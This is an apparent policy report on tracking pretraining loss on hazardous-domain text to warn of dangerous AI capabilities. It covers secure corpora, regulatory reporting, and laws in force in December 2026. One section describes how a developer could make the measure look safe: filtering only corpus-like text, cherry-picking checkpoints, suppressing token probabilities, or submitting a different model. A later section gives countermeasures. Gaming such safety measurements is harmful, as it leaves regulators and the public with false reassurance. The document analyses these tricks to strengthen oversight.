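For some subjects the most sensitive text is classified, so only a government can hold the corpus. Anthropic has worked on nuclear risks with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. It wrote the list at a classification level that permitted sharing.

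Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts, which let the company check the classifier without seeing classified information or showing the agency its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. In real use, however, it flagged some harmless conversations about news events.

A similar approach could work for loss. Government experts could approve a shareable proxy corpus, score several models on both the proxy and a classified corpus, and tell the developer only how closely the excess falls in loss agree. Human-written text would be a safer choice for the proxy than synthetic text, since models often predict machine-written text unusually well.

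The government could also run the model on its own systems. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic and the NNSA had spent more than a year looking for safe ways to deploy Claude in top secret environments. The text would never leave the government's systems, but the developer would have to trust the government with the model's parameters.

Getting the result out may be slow. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* tells staff who are unsure how sensitive their results are to protect them at the highest level the system handles until an authorised reviewer has examined them. The result for every checkpoint could be delayed unless reviewers agreed in advance that rounded losses were safe to release. The developer also could not read the documents to learn whether an alarm came from a leak or a change in style, so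 government staff would have to investigate.

A developer that relies on a government-held corpus also risks losing access to it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Defense Department was about to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work. The NNSA belongs to a different department, but its work with a developer could end in the same way.

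### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Validity | Security | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public proxy text | Untested for loss; leaves out unpublished know-how | Little to steal, and the model stays with the developer, but the text easily enters training data | Low, mainly for choosing new papers and removing copies from training data |
| Gated corpus at a third party | Probably better, if experts choose the text | Few copies to guard, but the model must enter an enclave or the developer must see the text | Moderate to high: expert time, secure computers and legal agreements |
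| Government-held corpus | Potentially best, though outsiders can't check the choice of text | Strong protection for the text, but the government may have to hold the model | Probably highest: cleared staff, classified computers and reviews before release |

SecureBio would be a plausible third party because it already controls access to the WMDP biology papers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Latest from the FMF* that it has also supported a virology test SecureBio built. Any third party that depends on industry money would need some protection from the companies whose models it measures.

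A developer could combine the first two arrangements by measuring loss on screened open papers at all 1,000 checkpoints and having the third party score about ten of those checkpoints on the gated corpus, to check whether the excess falls still agree. The model's parameters would then enter the enclave about ten times during the run instead of a thousand.

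## Reporting the numbers to regulators

In late 2026 two leading developers began to publish loss figures with safety limits in mind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a measure on which companies could base shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

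Both companies released general pretraining loss, with no separate figures for virology or exploit development. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, all scored on the same fixed set of held-out text from the company's codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. These figures could serve as the control in the comparison suggested earlier, which would test whether loss could have warned of OpenAI's recent jump in cyber ability. The comparison would also need loss on exploit text and at checkpoints within each run, which the released figures don't include.

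### What a report would contain

A regulator would need enough information to judge whether a fall in loss was unusual and whether the company had responded. The following invented report would do that for one checkpoint:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Number 400 of a planned 1,000; fingerprint filed on 8 May |
| Reference corpus | Virology, version 3, 500 documents, held by a third party |
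| Control corpus | Plant physiology, version 3, 5,000 documents |
| Hazardous-domain loss | 0.731 bits per byte, down from 0.760 at checkpoint 200 |
| Control-domain loss | 0.800 bits per byte, down from 0.820 at checkpoint 200 |
| Excess fall | 0.007 bits per byte (95% interval 0.004 to 0.010), with $b = 1.1$ from the company's previous run |
| Compute so far | $4 \times 10^{25}$ of a planned $10^{26}$ operations |
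| Training data | A filter removed 0.2% of documents; same mixture and learning rate since checkpoint 200 |
| Thresholds | Excess above 0.006: crossed. Hazardous-domain loss below 0.700: not crossed |
| Action | Biological capability tests began on 10 May; results due on 31 May |

With $b = 1.1$, the excess fall is 0.029 − 1.1 × 0.020 = 0.007. The interval covers only the chance error from the choice of documents, not uncertainty in $b$. If $b$ were 1.2, the excess would be 0.005 and there would be no alarm, so the regulator needs to know where the value of $b$ came from.

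The regulator could learn very little from the figure of 0.731 without the other entries. A corpus with long reference lists might give every model a low loss, and an alarm level that suits one developer's training data can be badly wrong for another's. Even models from the same developer can have equal losses but very different abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's gains in between came from post-training.

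Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measures how fast open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve at a fixed loss. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or a mixture. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading companies' closed models.

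The choice of unit also affects how models compare. OpenAI publishes its figures per token, and Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokeniser splits text into many more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Using bits per byte removes most of that difference. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's own series does not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and adds that the held-out set is small.

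Because loss can change quickly, it would be safer to tie a company's reports to compute than to dates, for example at every tenth of the planned total, and to require an extra report within days of any alarm. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities as loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI's successive models would cross a band of that width in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier pace. Loss can change even faster within a single run.

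### Compute or loss as the trigger

Regulators already use a simpler number, training compute. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes $10^{25}$ operations, and a now-defunct US executive order required companies to notify the government at $10^{26}$. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for picking out the models that deserve scrutiny. Capability tests then help to decide which safeguards those models need.

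A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. If a model will use a trillion parameters for each token and train on 20 trillion tokens, the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The developer can therefore notify a regulator based on its training plans. At that stage it can only forecast the loss on hazardous-domain text, and to do so it has to train smaller models on the same data.

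Compute is also easier than loss to check from outside. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. At that rate, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would occupy about 10,000 chips for a year. The data centre's owner can see that many chips at work without learning anything about the model's design. An outsider cannot calculate the loss without both the model's parameters and the held-out text.

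Algorithmic progress is a reason to report loss rather than rely on compute alone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take a tenth of that in about two years at the slow end, and in less than seven months at the fast end. A fixed compute threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models, while loss reflects a better pretraining method as soon as the model improves. A METR employee, speaking personally, called loss much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

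Total training compute and pretraining loss can both miss capabilities gained after pretraining. Epoch AI, in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind policy staff, estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI law. Reasoning training has since become far more productive per operation. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute, scored 77% on a set of hard science questions where GPT-4o scored 48%. A regulator would have seen little difference between the two models in total compute and none in pretraining loss.

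In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the small model itself, whereas a loss measurement would reflect whatever predictive ability it gained from the teacher.

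The two measures work best in sequence. Regulators can use planned compute to decide which companies must file reports, and then use hazardous-domain loss to decide which checkpoints need early tests. This would still leave out small specialised models, because a protein or genome model may never reach a compute threshold designed for chatbots. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and would leave those risks partly to other rules.

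### What a loss curve gives away

Companies treat loss as a trade secret for good reason. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he published them because shared safety measures seemed more urgent.

Reporting loss together with compute reveals the most to rivals. Suppose two companies each report $10^{26}$ operations, and on the same corpus one has 0.80 nats of removable loss and the other 0.76. By the conversion used earlier, that 5% difference is equivalent to about 2.8 times the compute. If the first company sees these figures, it learns that a method almost three times as efficient exists, which is useful even without the details. A common corpus makes losses easier for a regulator to compare, but it also makes this estimate more accurate for rivals. Within a run, a sudden drop in the loss curve can also show when the developer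 lowered the learning rate, and a drop in only one domain can show when it added specialist text.

Publishing hazardous-domain figures carries a further risk, because a table of which models best predict virology papers would help a thief choose which model to steal, or help someone choose which freely available model to fine-tune.

One answer is to let an outsider see everything and publish only the conclusions. Anthropic tried this with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data and could publish its main findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table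 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer, relied partly on a private version of the company's report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. People who saw the same private evidence could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, and readers of the public version had little way to judge who was right.

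On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and technology committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted version and acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) answered the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity can justify not publishing material, but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence.

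A loss-reporting rule could specify in advance who sees what. The regulator would receive the whole report, and the public would learn the corpus version, whether the model had crossed a threshold, and how the company responded. Rounding the figures and delaying their release would protect most of what competitors could use. But rounded, delayed figures would be little help to a parliament or an independent scientist checking whether the thresholds were sensible, so someone besides the company and the regulator would also need confidential access to the report.

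### Ways to make the loss look safe

A company under pressure to avoid an alarm would want its hazardous-domain loss to stay high, and it could keep the loss high without making the model any safer.

The simplest trick is to filter out only training text that resembles the reference corpus. If the corpus consists of journal articles, the company could remove virology articles and leave laboratory manuals, forum discussions and machine-written questions and answers on the same subjects. The model would predict articles badly and still learn many of the facts. This could happen without intent to deceive, because engineers who tune a filter until the measured loss goes up will end up with one that removes text like the corpus. Removing hazardous articles is a sensible precaution, so a regulator can't simply forbid such filtering and has to find out how well the model predicts text that presents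 the same knowledge in other forms.

A company could also make its results look less worrying by choosing which checkpoints to report. If it reported the last checkpoint before it lowered the learning rate, it would show a much less capable model than the finished one. It could also start the comparison late, after most of the excess fall in loss had taken place.

A company could also tamper with the probabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss on that text would be infinite. An inspector would spot this at once, but a milder version could be effective. Suppose one token in a thousand in the reference corpus normally costs the model 3 nats, and the company lowers the probability of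 those tokens to one in a billion. Each then costs 20.7 nats, and the average rises by

$$\frac{20.7 - 3}{1000} \approx 0.018 \text{ nats}$$

That is enough to hide the smallest excess that the basic 500-document example could detect. The inspector would have to look at the losses on individual tokens, where a few extreme values would stand out.

Finally, the company could submit the wrong model, such as a smaller version, a filtered copy, or one whose loss was high only because of easily reversed unlearning.

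Larsen and colleagues cautiously favour limits on loss. They think outside auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had obscured. They also warn that gaming the limits may be hard to distinguish from ordinary research, since a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or adopt an unusual tokeniser, for reasons unrelated to the regulator.

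### Checking the figures

The best defence against filtering is to test on text the company could not have known about. The corpus holder could keep a second collection hidden, written in different formats and partly after the company had fixed its training data, and replace it regularly. Documents differ so much in difficulty that changing them would normally ruin the comparison between checkpoints. But if the company has kept its checkpoints, the inspector can score an old one and a new one on the same fresh documents, and the comparison is as precise as it would be with a fixed corpus.

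The company must not be able to alter saved checkpoints without the regulator noticing. It can file a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it. The company should set the checkpoint schedule before training, for instance one checkpoint for every thousandth of the planned compute, so that it cannot pick favourable moments afterwards.

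An inspector could check the reported losses by re-measuring only a sample of them. If a company had falsified 50 of 1,000 losses, re-measuring ten checkpoints chosen at random would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one false figure, and re-measuring 60 would have about a 96% chance. A random sample would probably miss a lone false figure, though, and one may be enough for a company to avoid an alarm. The inspector should therefore also re-measure the checkpoints closest to the threshold and any whose losses don't fit the trend of neighbouring checkpoints.

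A matching fingerprint proves that the inspector measured the file that the company committed to. It doesn't prove that the file came from the declared training run. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check this, designed for rules on large training runs in general:

1. The chips used for training occasionally record fingerprints of the parameters in their memory.
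2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including its settings, the training data and saved checkpoints.
3. Inspectors take the records from a sample of chips and check that they match a declared run. They repeat short stretches of training to see whether one checkpoint really leads to the next.
4. Governments track the supply of advanced chips, so that a developer cannot train on a hidden cluster.

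Repeating one of a thousand equal segments of a training run takes 0.1% of the original compute. Repeating ten takes 1%, which is far more than scoring text takes but practical for a sample. Getting access to the training data and an inventory of the world's chips is harder. Barnett considers the inventory feasible while most computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and lists smuggling and secret military facilities among the threats to it.

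Such monitoring would make sense for a treaty between rivals. Barnett notes that it may not apply directly where a government relies mainly on companies to report the results of their own safety policies. In that setting, committed checkpoints and an inspector with text hidden from the company would catch most of the tricks above, and penalties for false statements could deter many of the rest.

### What the law covers in December 2026

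None of the main laws on advanced AI mentions loss on hazardous text, whether measured during or after training, but most allow a company to report it.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering training in progress. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the $10^{25}$ threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. The provider must also evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. The technical documentation must cover the compute used and, for models with systemic risk, the evaluation methods and results. It could include a loss series, but the Act does not require one. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand further information when it needs it to check compliance, and to evaluate a model itself, so it might be able to get the loss figures even if a company does not volunteer them.

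The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they define themselves. The code's examples of triggers include training compute and stages of development. Hazardous-domain loss would work well as either the light evaluation or an additional trigger. Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release, and could include the loss results in it.

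California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A company could include a loss threshold in its framework and would then have to follow it. The law does not require companies to report loss figures during a training run. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, but they must describe the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

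Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety measures. It also gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. A company could include tracking loss on hazardous-domain text during training among its published measures, but the Act does not require this, and an alarm would not in itself be an incident.

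The US federal arrangement mostly applies after training. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. Officials with that access could measure a finished model's loss if they received its token probabilities, but they could not tell when during training the loss had fallen. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how the framework works, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company supplies loss figures.

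AI companies also made a looser promise, in a White House accord, to establish safety standards and best practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connects Pachocki's proposal to this accord and suggests that discussing loss could further its aims.

### Proposals that go further

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after their methods for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour have reached a specific milestone. These would be limits on general progress, and the proposal does not specify who would judge compliance. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set. That is plausible for ordinary text, but if the text were hazardous, the third party would also have to guard it.

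They worry mainly that companies stopped by a limit would keep improving their methods. The unused progress could leak, or produce a sudden leap in capability once the limit was lifted. A duty to report hazardous-domain loss would avoid this as long as an alarm led only to tests. If regulators began to pause training whenever the alarm went off, the problem would return.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In a letter to Byrne, White describes this wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI).

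The evaluators inside companies would matter most for hazardous-domain loss. With direct access to a run, they could score raw checkpoints as they appeared, so the company would have much less opportunity to choose convenient ones or submit the wrong model. Their power to block training would let them act on what they found. The waiting period is less relevant, because deciding whether a model is "much stronger" requires a measure of general ability, and a low loss on virology papers would be a poor reason to keep a model from doing programming work.

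David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that new competitors can't afford. Scoring text costs little, so loss reporting alone adds little to the cost of complying. Secure computers, expert-selected texts and legal agreements cost a small company about as much as a large one, but a compute threshold would spare most newcomers these costs.

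Others doubt that delay achieves enough. Larsen and colleagues point out that holding back the use of finished models lets unused capability build up, much as a limit on loss lets unused methods build up. In Byrne's view, Anthropic's refusal to release the METR evidence added to concern that companies put competition ahead of public safety. A law that created inside evaluators but let the company decide what they could pass on would leave a parliamentary committee dependent on what the company chose to release, as Byrne's is now.
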